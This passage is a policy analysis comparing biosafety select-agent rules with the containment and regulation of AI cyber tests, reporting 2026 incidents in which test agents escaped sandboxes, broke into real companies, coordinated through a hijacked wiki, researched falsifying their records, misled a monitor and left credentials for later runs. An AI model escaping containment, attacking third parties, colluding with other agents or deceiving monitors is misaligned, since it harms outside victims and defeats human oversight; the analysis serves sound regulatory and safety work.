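The three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. All took place in test environments operated by Irregular, an Israeli security company. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. As in OpenAI's tests, the classifiers and monitoring that protect released models were off. The models still had their safety training, so they were not helpful-only versions.

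The worst damage came from four runs of Claude Opus 4.7. The fictional company it was meant to attack shared its name with a real one, and the model broke into the real company and reached several hundred rows of its data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. In the third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then stopped when it identified the company as real.

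Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by 30 July, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The victim of an April incident could have waited three months to be told, and there is no sign that it would ever have found out on its own.

Anthropic first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had reason to think that everything they found was part of the exercise. It withdrew much of that defence in a later assessment, which found that Mythos 5 had ignored strong evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers re-ran parts of the test with clearer evidence, the model usually carried on attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. The internal model continued in most of the re-runs, so its original decision to stop was partly luck.

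The count also changed. The first search had missed a set of records, so Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts from a much wider range of work. It found no incidents of similar severity beyond the four it already knew about, which involved seven runs in all. Most of those transcripts did not come from cyber tests, so dividing seven by 481 million would understate the risk of such a test. The original figure of one in 23,500 is closer to that risk, though it also depends on how often the connection was open.

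The two companies' failures therefore had different causes. Anthropic's models each got out separately because there was no barrier, so better isolation would have prevented those incidents. OpenAI had isolated its models, but they looked for weaknesses in the isolation and broke through it together.

### Incidents elsewhere

AISI also had an incident that month. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems and contained the problem within about an hour. Agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across 10 of 122 runs. The activity had begun on 25 July, according to AISI's technical paper, which Willison (2026) quotes on his software and AI blog.

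According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, had disabled some of the developers' safeguards and had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online, so no barrier failed in this case. In the most serious episode, Mythos 5 invented identities and tried unsuccessfully to influence the people who maintain open-source software. AISI knew of no resulting harm.

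Meta also disclosed an incident. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* reports that Irregular operated the environments in the Meta and Anthropic incidents and in a separate incident involving OpenAI. Its involvement does not prove that it was at fault each time, but a mistake by one contractor can expose several developers at once. A rule that covered only the developers' own buildings would not address this risk.

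### What a select agent laboratory would have owed

The test machine is the nearest equivalent of a safety cabinet, and OpenAI's shared service was outside it. By that comparison, the activity that staff saw on 27 June was already a release, like a spill on the laboratory floor. A registered laboratory would have had to report it to the government immediately, even though nobody outside had been harmed. A report would not automatically have stopped the tests, but someone without a stake in the results could have asked what had changed before the tests resumed on 7 July.

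Such a rule would have helped only if staff had recognised what they were seeing. OpenAI employees on different teams knew different parts of what had happened, and staff at Dugway had even less idea that anything was wrong. A broad definition of a release makes one easier to recognise, because staff don't have to judge whether an event is serious before reporting it.

OpenAI told Hugging Face within about a day of the alert on 19 July, though by then the break-in was nine days old. Anthropic contacted the victims three days after identifying its incidents. Neither company reported immediately, and three days is a long time for a company not to know that someone has its passwords. AISI came closest to the biological standard by briefing Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on the day it discovered its incident.

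The AI companies disclosed more to the public than biology's rules require. Laboratories that handle select agents must report accidents to the government, and the programme publishes yearly totals without naming them. OpenAI published a long technical account, and Anthropic released a full transcript of the Mythos 5 run. A good rule for AI would require both reports to a regulator, which can look for patterns across companies, and public disclosure, because victims need to know which passwords to change.

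### Investigation by invitation

A laboratory that reports a release cannot choose who investigates it, because the programme reviews every report. When CDC had an accident in 2014, inspectors from the Agriculture Department investigated so that CDC would not be inspecting itself.

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to carry out a review. Three researchers spent six days at the company, took no fee and studied about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI limited the review to events between 26 June and 13 July and to seven questions about the agents' behaviour. The review did not cover the warning signs in May, the damage to OpenAI's own infrastructure, the quality of the safeguards or the company's response. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, although METR says that nothing important was removed without a note in the text.

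Readers who discussed *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the forum LessWrong thought these terms were too narrow for the review to count as independent. The researchers could not question the model most responsible. They also had to use AI to read the transcripts, and they mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. METR acknowledges that it depends on good relations with companies and that it worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders.

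These are serious limits, but the review still produced findings that OpenAI had no obvious wish to publicise, and OpenAI twice invited the researchers back when their data proved incomplete. The review could not establish whether OpenAI should have acted on the alert of 27 June. That question matters more to anyone writing rules than what the agents said to one another.

Anthropic has agreed to wider terms. METR has at least eight weeks, can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and can interview employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. Both reviews depend on the companies' consent, though the European Commission has reportedly put its own questions to both companies.

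### Biosafety levels for AI tests

In 2023 Anthropic introduced "AI Safety Levels", loosely modelled on the biosafety levels. Anthropic's levels dealt mainly with the theft of model weights and the misuse of released models. A scale for test environments would need to address the risk of a model breaking out of its environment.

The biosafety idea that the containment level should depend on both the agent and the procedure also works well for AI. The same model may need no special network barrier for a multiple-choice virology test, where the main hazard is the transcript, but a very strong one for a hacking exercise. OpenAI found that AI agents became more likely to join the message board the longer they could work on a task. In later experiments, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the exercise could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with a normal product's instructions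 and software. Long runs and impossible tasks are therefore a little like lab procedures that put spores into the air, because they raise the risk without any change in the agent.

The accidents at CDC and Dugway also closely resemble Anthropic's. In each case, people relaxed their precautions because they believed, without anyone having properly checked, that the spores were dead or the network was closed. The remedy used in biology, proving that the method works and documenting each use, would have suited Anthropic's problem.

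It would have done less for OpenAI's. Inspectors can certify a room for work with bacteria and come back later, because bacteria do not look for a way out and a filter that stops anthrax today will stop it next year if someone maintains it. An AI model can search for weaknesses and pass on what it finds, and its successor may defeat a barrier that held the previous version. OpenAI's repaired service lasted about a day, and AISI's Zero Energy network held against GPT-5.6 Sol but not against the models that followed it. A certificate for an AI test environment would be worth little once a stronger model arrived.

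Models can also interfere with the evidence. METR found that agents had researched ways to falsify their own records, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained some false output. The trials were small, and METR saw no sign that agents had altered the underlying source of the transcripts. Still, investigators of an AI accident have to check whether the model tampered with the records, a concern that doesn't arise when a laboratory accident involves a virus.

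Containment can also make a cyber test less realistic. A sealed lab is less convenient for a virologist, but the virus behaves in much the same way there. A cyber test loses some of its value if the network is nothing like a real one. Agents may need to install software or look up a published flaw, as human attackers do, and OpenAI's shared service existed to meet that need. Developers can instead copy the necessary software and web pages into a sealed network in advance, but this takes work, and the copy may lack a page that a real attacker would have used. A realistic simulation also makes it harder for a model to tell when it has left the simulation.

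Staff can end an AI run by switching off the computers, which is an advantage over biology, where nobody can recall a virus that has begun to spread. No model copied itself elsewhere in any of Anthropic's incidents. But switching off the model does not undo the damage. The malicious software from the Mythos 5 run could have stayed online if the library's own security system had not removed it.

### What the companies changed

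OpenAI blocked ExploitGym, shut down the family of research models involved and locked away their weights. It removed the shared service from the test environment. High-risk tests now run on isolated virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls, so a model should no longer be able to escape by exploiting a single unknown flaw.

OpenAI also changed who can stop a test. Automated monitors now read the models' written reasoning and actions during training and evaluation, and OpenAI wants them to alert staff within 30 minutes of anything worrying. If the staff on call cannot establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. That rule would probably have stopped the run of 27 June. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The claim is plausible,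 but the company built the system knowing what it had missed, and the next incident may be different.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes similar repairs. The company paused its cyber tests while it moved the riskiest to stronger isolation and built a classifier that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to accept a set of rules:

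- The test has no internet access by default, and someone verifies this before every evaluation.
- The model first tries to escape under close supervision, so that people can find the holes before the real runs begin.
- The evaluator confirms that the task has a solution.
- The prompt states which targets are allowed, and it tells the model not to use the internet instead of assuring it that there is none.
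- A monitor watches the run as it happens and ends it if the model goes out of bounds.

These requirements come close to a biosafety manual for cyber tests, and the one to find a solution first directly addresses what went wrong in ExploitGym. They bind evaluators only because Anthropic controls access to its models. Anthropic can relax them at any time, and it already allows exceptions when a test needs the internet.

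Anthropic also tested its new defences on the old incidents, and the live blocking system caught them reliably. A separate monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 run because it treated the model's claim that everything was simulated as true. In a replica of that scenario, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Those models' harmful actions always followed a stated belief that they were in a simulation. That belief was correct in this test, so the figures may overstate what the models would do on the real internet. Even so, at a rate anywhere near 30%, preventing harm would still depend mainly on the test environment's containment.

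## How permission is suspended or withdrawn

Federal officials can order a laboratory that handles select agents to stop work when containment fails. No US official had a comparable power over the AI tests of July 2026, so OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to stop and restart.

### From closer monitoring to prison

The Federal Select Agent Program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions* sorts violations into three levels. An out-of-date list of approved staff is a low-level violation. A false ceiling that an intruder could get through without special tools is a moderate one. Serious violations include giving an unapproved person access to a select agent, carrying out a restricted experiment without permission and refusing to let inspectors in. Officials may treat a minor violation as more serious if the laboratory repeats it.

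They can respond in five ways:

| Sanction | Reason | Effect on the work |
|---|---|---|
| Increased monitoring | The laboratory seems to be having difficulty following the rules | Continues, perhaps with extra inspections |
| Corrective action plan | Several violations point to a systemic failure | Continues while the laboratory fixes the problems to a timetable |
| Immediate action | A serious danger that officials can limit by stopping or changing one activity | Stops for a particular agent, room or lead scientist |
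| Suspension | Imminent danger to health, agriculture or security | All select agent work stops, but the laboratory may keep its agents in secure storage |
| Revocation | The laboratory can't or won't comply and is a threat, or can't even store its agents securely | Ends, and the laboratory gives up its agents |

A corrective action plan is voluntary, but a laboratory that declines one has to fix everything within 30 days. Immediate action might follow if one of the three barriers around a Tier 1 agent is missing, or if the filters that clean a laboratory's exhaust air fail their certification.

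Fines and prosecutions are separate from these steps. The programme refers cases for fines to the health department's inspector general or to the Agriculture Department, and suspected crimes to the FBI. It refers every suspension to outside investigators. The 2002 law originally capped fines at $250,000 for a person and $500,000 for an institution. Possessing a select agent without registration can lead to five years in prison, or ten if the law bars that person from having select agents.

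Officials seldom close a laboratory. Anderson-Samways and Acharya count about ten suspensions and revocations by 2016, fewer than one a year since the programme began. About 300 institutions were registered in 2016. Closures may be rare because milder sanctions usually work, or because officials are reluctant to stop important research.

### Texas A&M in 2007

In February 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis after helping to clean a chamber used to expose animals to airborne *Brucella*. She did not have approval to work with the bacteria. She recovered, but the university did not report the infection until April 2007, after the Sunshine Project, a small group that campaigned against biological weapons, had asked for its records. The university had also failed to report blood tests suggesting that three other workers had been exposed to the bacterium that causes Q fever.

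CDC stopped the *Brucella* work that April and suspended all the university's select agent research on 30 June. Inspectors then found more violations, including missing vials, access by unapproved people and unauthorised experiments. In February 2008 the university agreed to pay $1 million, a record for the programme. Nearly eight months into the suspension, it still could not restart the research until CDC confirmed that it had corrected the problems.

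The university would probably not have lost its permission over the infection alone, since laboratories report many accidents every year and carry on working. Its failure to report was much more damaging. But severe sanctions can also discourage laboratories from reporting accidents, and in this case a campaigner's request for records revealed what the university had not reported.

### Fort Detrick in 2019

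The Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, where Bruce Ivins had worked, lost its permission even though nobody was known to have been infected. In May 2018 a flood damaged the steam plant that sterilised its wastewater. The institute switched to a chemical system, which leaked and had mechanical problems. CDC inspectors also found that staff had not followed some containment procedures and that their training had lapsed.

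In July 2019, the CDC ordered the institute to stop its select agent work, which included research on Ebola and plague. The institute retrained staff and worked on its wastewater system. The CDC let it restart a limited set of studies in November, and full operations resumed in late March 2020, about eight months after the order. The suspension halted research on defences against dangerous diseases for much of that time.

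The CDC acted because the barriers were unreliable, without waiting for someone to fall ill. By that standard, OpenAI's alert of 27 June would have been enough reason to stop the tests.

### When the government inspects itself

CDC could judge the Fort Detrick laboratory with some independence because the Army belongs to a different department. CDC and the Agriculture Department, which run the select agent programme, are less independent of their own laboratories, so they inspect each other's. GAO still found in 2017 that the programme was not structurally independent of all the laboratories it oversaw.

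The public also can do little to check how strict the agencies are with their own laboratories. *USA Today* reported in 2016 that one of the few laboratories to have had a permit suspended belonged to the CDC, which had not announced the suspension. Fines are of little use against a government laboratory, since they would mostly move money from one public budget to another, but stopping its work hurts it as much as it would a private one.

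A similar conflict could arise in AI. If Britain made AISI the regulator of dangerous tests, AISI would be responsible for inspecting its own test ranges, including the systems involved in its July incident. Another body would have to inspect them instead.

### What an AI lab could lose

The narrowest sanction would stop one type of test. For example, an order against long hacking exercises would have halted ExploitGym, the test from which OpenAI's agents escaped, but allowed multiple-choice virology tests to continue.

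A regulator could instead forbid a lab from keeping a dangerous version of a model, such as one fine-tuned to be better at hacking. Deleting or locking away that version's weights would protect against misuse by staff, but someone could still steal the ordinary model and alter it.

Stopping training would keep a model from becoming more capable. It could also prevent some accidents, since OpenAI's problems began in training runs. But a long halt would leave expensive computers idle while competitors kept training, so a company would fight the order and a regulator would need good evidence.

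Blocking a release would protect the public from misuse and cost the company sales, but it would do little about a model that escapes before release, as OpenAI's internal research model did.

### Why stopping tests can raise the risk

Suspending Fort Detrick's work reduced the danger, because a virus in a locked freezer infects nobody and staff can keep it there without doing more research on it. Suspending only an AI lab's tests is different, because the model can keep running for customers or the company's own engineers while nobody measures what it can do.

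Suppose a regulator suspends a company's cyber tests because of a badly configured network, and the company finishes training a new model two weeks later. If the company releases the model anyway, the suspension will have prevented some risky tests, but millions of people will have access to a model whose cyber capabilities haven't been tested. The company would also have to guess how strong the model's safeguards should be.

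This argument is weaker for a short pause with no new model on the way, because earlier results still apply. It also can't justify continuing every test. The July tests were meant to measure the risk of cyberattacks but caused actual attacks, and a result from a leaking test environment may not be worth another break-in.

A regulator could avoid most of the problem by linking the two permissions. Until a company could test a model safely, it could not release the model or expand its internal use. That would be closer to a laboratory suspension, in which the dangerous material stays in storage. Another option is to move the tests to a competent outside team with a better-contained site. Linking the permissions would give the company a strong reason to repair its test environment quickly, but also a stronger reason to hide an accident, as Texas A&M did.

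The companies' own decisions show that the terms of a restart matter a great deal. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, before it knew how many organisations its models had attacked. It left its released models available, and says their safeguards would have blocked the attacks. Those models had also been tested earlier, so pausing evaluations was less dangerous than it would have been for a new model.

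OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, soon after repairing the service that its agents had taken over. The agents got out again the next day. A suspended laboratory would have needed an inspector's agreement to restart, and the inspector could have refused until the whole environment was secure, not just the repaired part.

Repairing the original flaw may not be enough, because agents can leave behind working credentials. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal model in a later test run found signing keys left by earlier agents and used them to create a new administrator login. An AI lab therefore needs to replace passwords and keys before it tests again.

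OpenAI later went beyond stopping tests. In August it slowed model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) records that OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in late September after discovering that agents had used US government websites in unexpected ways. Two days after announcing that pause, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns.

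By November OpenAI had GPT-6.2 Astra ready for AISI to test. OpenAI may have had good reasons to think the work was safe again, but it did not need a regulator's agreement.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The closest case to a revocation in AI so far involved released models rather than tests. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted cyber defenders. Both products used the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards.

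Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. The order arrived by letter at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

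The department acted under export control law by sending an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says that the department had often sent such letters about computer chips bound for China, but never one this broad. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

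The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds: a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation covering items that might reach foreign military intelligence services.

Both were doubtful grounds for cutting off users of an online service. The department had advised companies since 2009 that using software remotely, without receiving the code, was not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought it lacked that power. One of Anthropic's customers, which had employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's authority.

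The danger cited in the letter was also hard for Anthropic to answer. It was a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models, and a company can hardly prove that this will never happen. Anthropic understood from officials that the immediate concern was a jailbreak of Fable 5, a problem that a company can fix.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got the model to find several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that less capable models could do the same. It still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

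Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the jailbreak, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported its position. The government also had some reason to worry, because someone had got past the safeguards within days of the release and the underlying model was unusually good at hacking. That could have justified a short restriction while officials checked the report. It is harder to see why they needed to restrict every foreign user without giving Anthropic details of their concern.

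On 26 June the department let selected partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, the company had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

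These terms resemble the conditions of a licence, but they don't specify how capable a model or how serious a jailbreak must be to prompt another order. A laboratory, by contrast, can read examples of the violations that might lead to its closure. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the government's approach to approving models "almost vibes-based".

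Many of the order's critics accept that the government needs some power to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic itself says officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, says the action against Mythos may have been legitimate but calls for mandatory disclosure and court review of such orders. The think tank's main worry is that a president could use a secret system to punish one company and help its competitor. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, so the order was bound to look like retaliation even if it was well founded.

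The order restricted testing less than a ban on evaluations would have, because Anthropic's American staff could still study the models while the public could not use them. But the order shut out foreign employees, and its wording would also have covered the British testers at AISI, who had helped test Fable's safeguards before release. An exception for approved testers would have preserved access for more of the people who could judge whether the jailbreak mattered.

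### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would give the government a clearer power to stop an AI system. It would require large AI companies to be able to stop running a model, cut off its users and shut it down, and to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days.

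Covered incidents include a model sabotaging an order to shut it down, hiding its abilities from a monitor, or escaping its operator's control. Unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage also counts. After such an incident, the department could order a response proportionate to the danger, from blocking certain accounts to a complete shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, much as a suspended laboratory may keep its agents in storage. The department would check that the company had complied.

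A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If officials did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Officials setting a fine would have to consider whether the company had disclosed the violation voluntarily, which might slightly reduce the incentive to hide violations.

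The act would probably not have covered the attack on Hugging Face. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack began in a test. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents escaped, because the act defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the act doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the exclusion still applied. The act also covers only technology that a company offers to others, so it would leave out the internal research model.

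The act applies to technology that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop and earned its company at least $500 million in the previous calendar year. Read strictly, that would exclude even a released model in its first year on sale, though the department could change the definitions.

Excluding tests is reasonable because evaluators deliberately try to make models resist shutdown or hide their abilities, and a company might test less if every successful attempt could lead to a shutdown order. But the exclusion exempts this work without requiring registration, vetted staff or advance approval. Limiting it to events that stay inside the test environment would protect honest testing without excusing a model's escape.

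The gap may be partly an accident of timing. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI publicly said its models were responsible. Two days after that announcement, the sponsors introduced the bill with the exclusion still in it.

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. Otherwise he would have to reintroduce it in the next House, where Democrats will have a majority and he will hold the party's fourth-highest post.

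## What now permits AI labs to elicit hazardous capabilities

As of December 2026, an AI lab does not need permission under European Union, United States or British rules to switch off a model's safeguards and draw out its most dangerous abilities. The existing rules mostly deal with releasing a model, reporting accidents, or handling material that is already illegal for other reasons, such as nuclear secrets.

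| Rule | Who may do the work | Main conditions | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Any developer, before a model reaches the market | Other EU law applies; duties during development are in dispute | The EU's AI Office, mostly after the event |
| California's SB 53 | Any developer | Large developers publish and follow their own safety rules, and report some incidents | State officials |
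| US testing agreements | Government evaluators whom a company agrees to admit | Negotiated terms | The company and the agency |
| White House accord | The six companies that signed | Safety teams and outside audits | Auditors whom the companies hire |
| US nuclear secrecy law | People with a clearance who need the information | Approved premises and handling | The Energy Department |

### Europe's two research exclusions

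The EU AI Act's *Article 2* excludes from the law models and systems developed and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". It also excludes "any research, testing or development activity" that takes place before a model or system goes on the market or into service. The EU's 2026 amendments to the act kept both exclusions.

A lab doesn't have to apply for either exclusion. It needs no registration, vetted staff or approved test site, and no official can withdraw an exclusion after an accident. Recital 25 of the EU AI Act, part of the preamble that courts use to interpret the law, adds only that research should follow recognised ethical and professional standards and other EU law.

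A company can't claim the scientific exclusion for everything its researchers do, because Recital 25 treats "product-oriented" research separately, as Pistillo (2025) points out in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*. The act doesn't define either kind of research, so Pistillo borrows a test from the EU's chemicals law, which regulates laboratory-scale work more lightly if it is done under controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year. By that standard, training a small model to deceive in order to study deception would probably count as science, but testing the next commercial model for hacking skills probably wouldn't, because the results help the company decide how to sell it. Pistillo acknowledges that scale is a poor guide, though, since some scientific research, such as the work at the Large Hadron Collider, is done on an enormous scale.

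Commercial labs therefore rely mainly on the exclusion for testing before release. That exclusion ends when a model goes into service, and Pistillo argues that this can happen inside the company, for example when engineers start using a new model to write code. The European Commission's question-and-answer document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) offers some support, because it describes an exception for models used only for certain internal processes that excludes the most powerful models. Even so, the act refers to use "in the Union", so a model that only staff in San Francisco can reach may still fall outside the act.

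The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The act defines this as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, which doesn't describe an escape very well. A company that deliberately gave an agent open internet access, as Britain's AISI did in July, would come closer to meeting the definition.

### Duties that begin during development

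Other parts of the EU AI Act seem to imply that it does apply before release. Its strictest duties cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes to include any trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. *Article 55* requires providers of these models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing. The act therefore requires companies to look for dangerous capabilities, but it has no system for licensing this work.

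The same article requires providers to assess and reduce risks from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of these models. Providers must also protect the models and their physical infrastructure against cyberattack and report serious incidents without undue delay. *Recital 115* of the EU AI Act refers to incidents caused by a model's "development or use".

A code of practice explains how a company can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. According to Pistillo, signatories agree to continue developing a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. This condition applies to development itself, but the company judges whether the risks are acceptable.

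The code also sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for reporting incidents, depending on severity, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns on AI risk. Updates are due every four weeks, and a final report is due within 60 days after the problem is resolved. A company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach to officials, rather than to the public, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

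The wiki incident exposed a gap in the code. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and filled it with about 18,000 posts, using it to pass messages to one another. Nobody was hurt and no secrets leaked, so the episode fits none of the code's categories neatly. OpenAI filed a report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, but the Commission would not say when. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes another case, in which OpenAI's models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a library of software packages. Brussels has said that OpenAI failed to submit a required report in that case.

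A select agent laboratory must report a spill even if it harms nobody. The European code mostly requires reports only after harm has occurred, so officials may not hear about the small failures that come before a large one.

### Does the act cover a test that escapes?

The summer's break-ins have forced the Commission, the EU's executive, to take a position on this question. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Its AI Office had judged the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient and had sent them formal requests for information, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026).

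Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks the act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) also quotes an unnamed Commission official who partly agrees, saying "We won't enforce in the testing phase." But the official argues that the act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has European customers. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

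Scannell's reading of the exclusion is the plainer one. Article 2 determines whether the rest of the act applies, and it contains no exception for tests that go wrong. A recital can help explain an article but can't override it. The act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) acknowledge.

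However, the duty to manage risks from "development" would mean very little if it began only after a model's release. The Commission told Soares that providers' obligations apply from the start of the large pre-training run until the model is retired. According to PPC Land, the Commission's guidelines define a model's life cycle the same way. The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the act means.

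The answer may differ between models in the same incident. If a model was already on sale in Europe when the company tested it, the exclusion for activity "prior to" release no longer applies. OpenAI's case is harder for the Commission because most of the activity came from its unreleased research model. On a strict reading, the act would apply the fewest rules to the model with the fewest restraints. That is a good reason to change the act, but it doesn't prove that the strict reading is wrong. If the Commission can show that staff used the research model for ordinary work in Europe, its best argument might be that OpenAI had put the model into service internally.

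*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's reporting that formal proceedings could open in December or January. Bloomberg's sources suggested another approach, in which the Commission would treat the break-ins as evidence that the companies had failed to assess the risks of their internal research. The Commission says it is still studying the companies' replies.

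### What the AI Office can demand

Whatever the Commission decides about escapes, the AI Office has been able since 2 August 2026 to restrict or withdraw a model on the market, or order its recall. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European Commission can also test models itself. Under its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it may ask a company for a model's weights, its source code, the computers that run it, and every level of access the company's own employees have. That could include versions without safeguards. Officials can make the company switch off any logging that would reveal what they are testing. In an emergency, they can temporarily keep a model off the market based on initial evidence that the company has broken the rules.

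The Commission can appoint outside experts to do this work, and its conditions for them are closer to a trusted-actor rule than anything it requires of the labs. It has to consider whether an expert shares owners, managers or staff with the provider, and whether the expert has had a contract with the provider in at least the previous 12 months. Experts must follow security protocols and declare their interests, and the Commission can dismiss them if they lose their independence or fail to protect confidential information. The rule on contracts could count against some of the most experienced evaluators, since labs usually give them access under contract.

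The regulation contains much less detail on how the experts should contain a dangerous model. Its security provisions mainly protect business secrets, and an evaluator could keep those secrets while leaving the model connected to a network.

The AI Office has begun using its powers to ask about containment. Its first formal requests, according to Soares, went to more than 30 providers and covered topics including security, such as whether models run in environments they can't break out of. A European Commission scientific panel of 60 independent advisers also supports the office, and it held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping human control. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the act, told Soares that the office still needs more political backing, money and expertise.

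Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, sees a more basic problem with these powers, which is that a company can respond to a market restriction by saying it has shut down the offending model and moved to another one. He suggests that regulators specify which precautions they could require, such as cutting off internet access until a company has fixed its safety problems. That would regulate the test itself, which is where the exclusion is most likely to obstruct regulators.

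### American companies' own rules

In the United States, the nearest thing to permission for a dangerous test is a frontier safety framework, which the company itself writes and can change. These frameworks have usually covered when a model is safe to release in more detail than how to run a dangerous test safely.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some of these promises enforceable. It applies most fully to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. These companies must publish a framework and follow it, and they face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The framework must cover both internal use of models and releases, and companies must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. A company that trains models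 more efficiently could stay below the computing threshold, however dangerous its models become.

The first public accusation under the law led to a dispute over the wording of a framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without extra precautions that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the precautions applied only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods, and that the wording was ambiguous. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said it "doesn't look ambiguous to me" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI also said that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. OpenAI had therefore written the condition, chosen the evidence and decided that the condition didn't apply, and a court could overrule that decision only after the release.

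SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's emergency services office within 15 days. If an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The definition also covers a model deceiving its developer to get round controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, except in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

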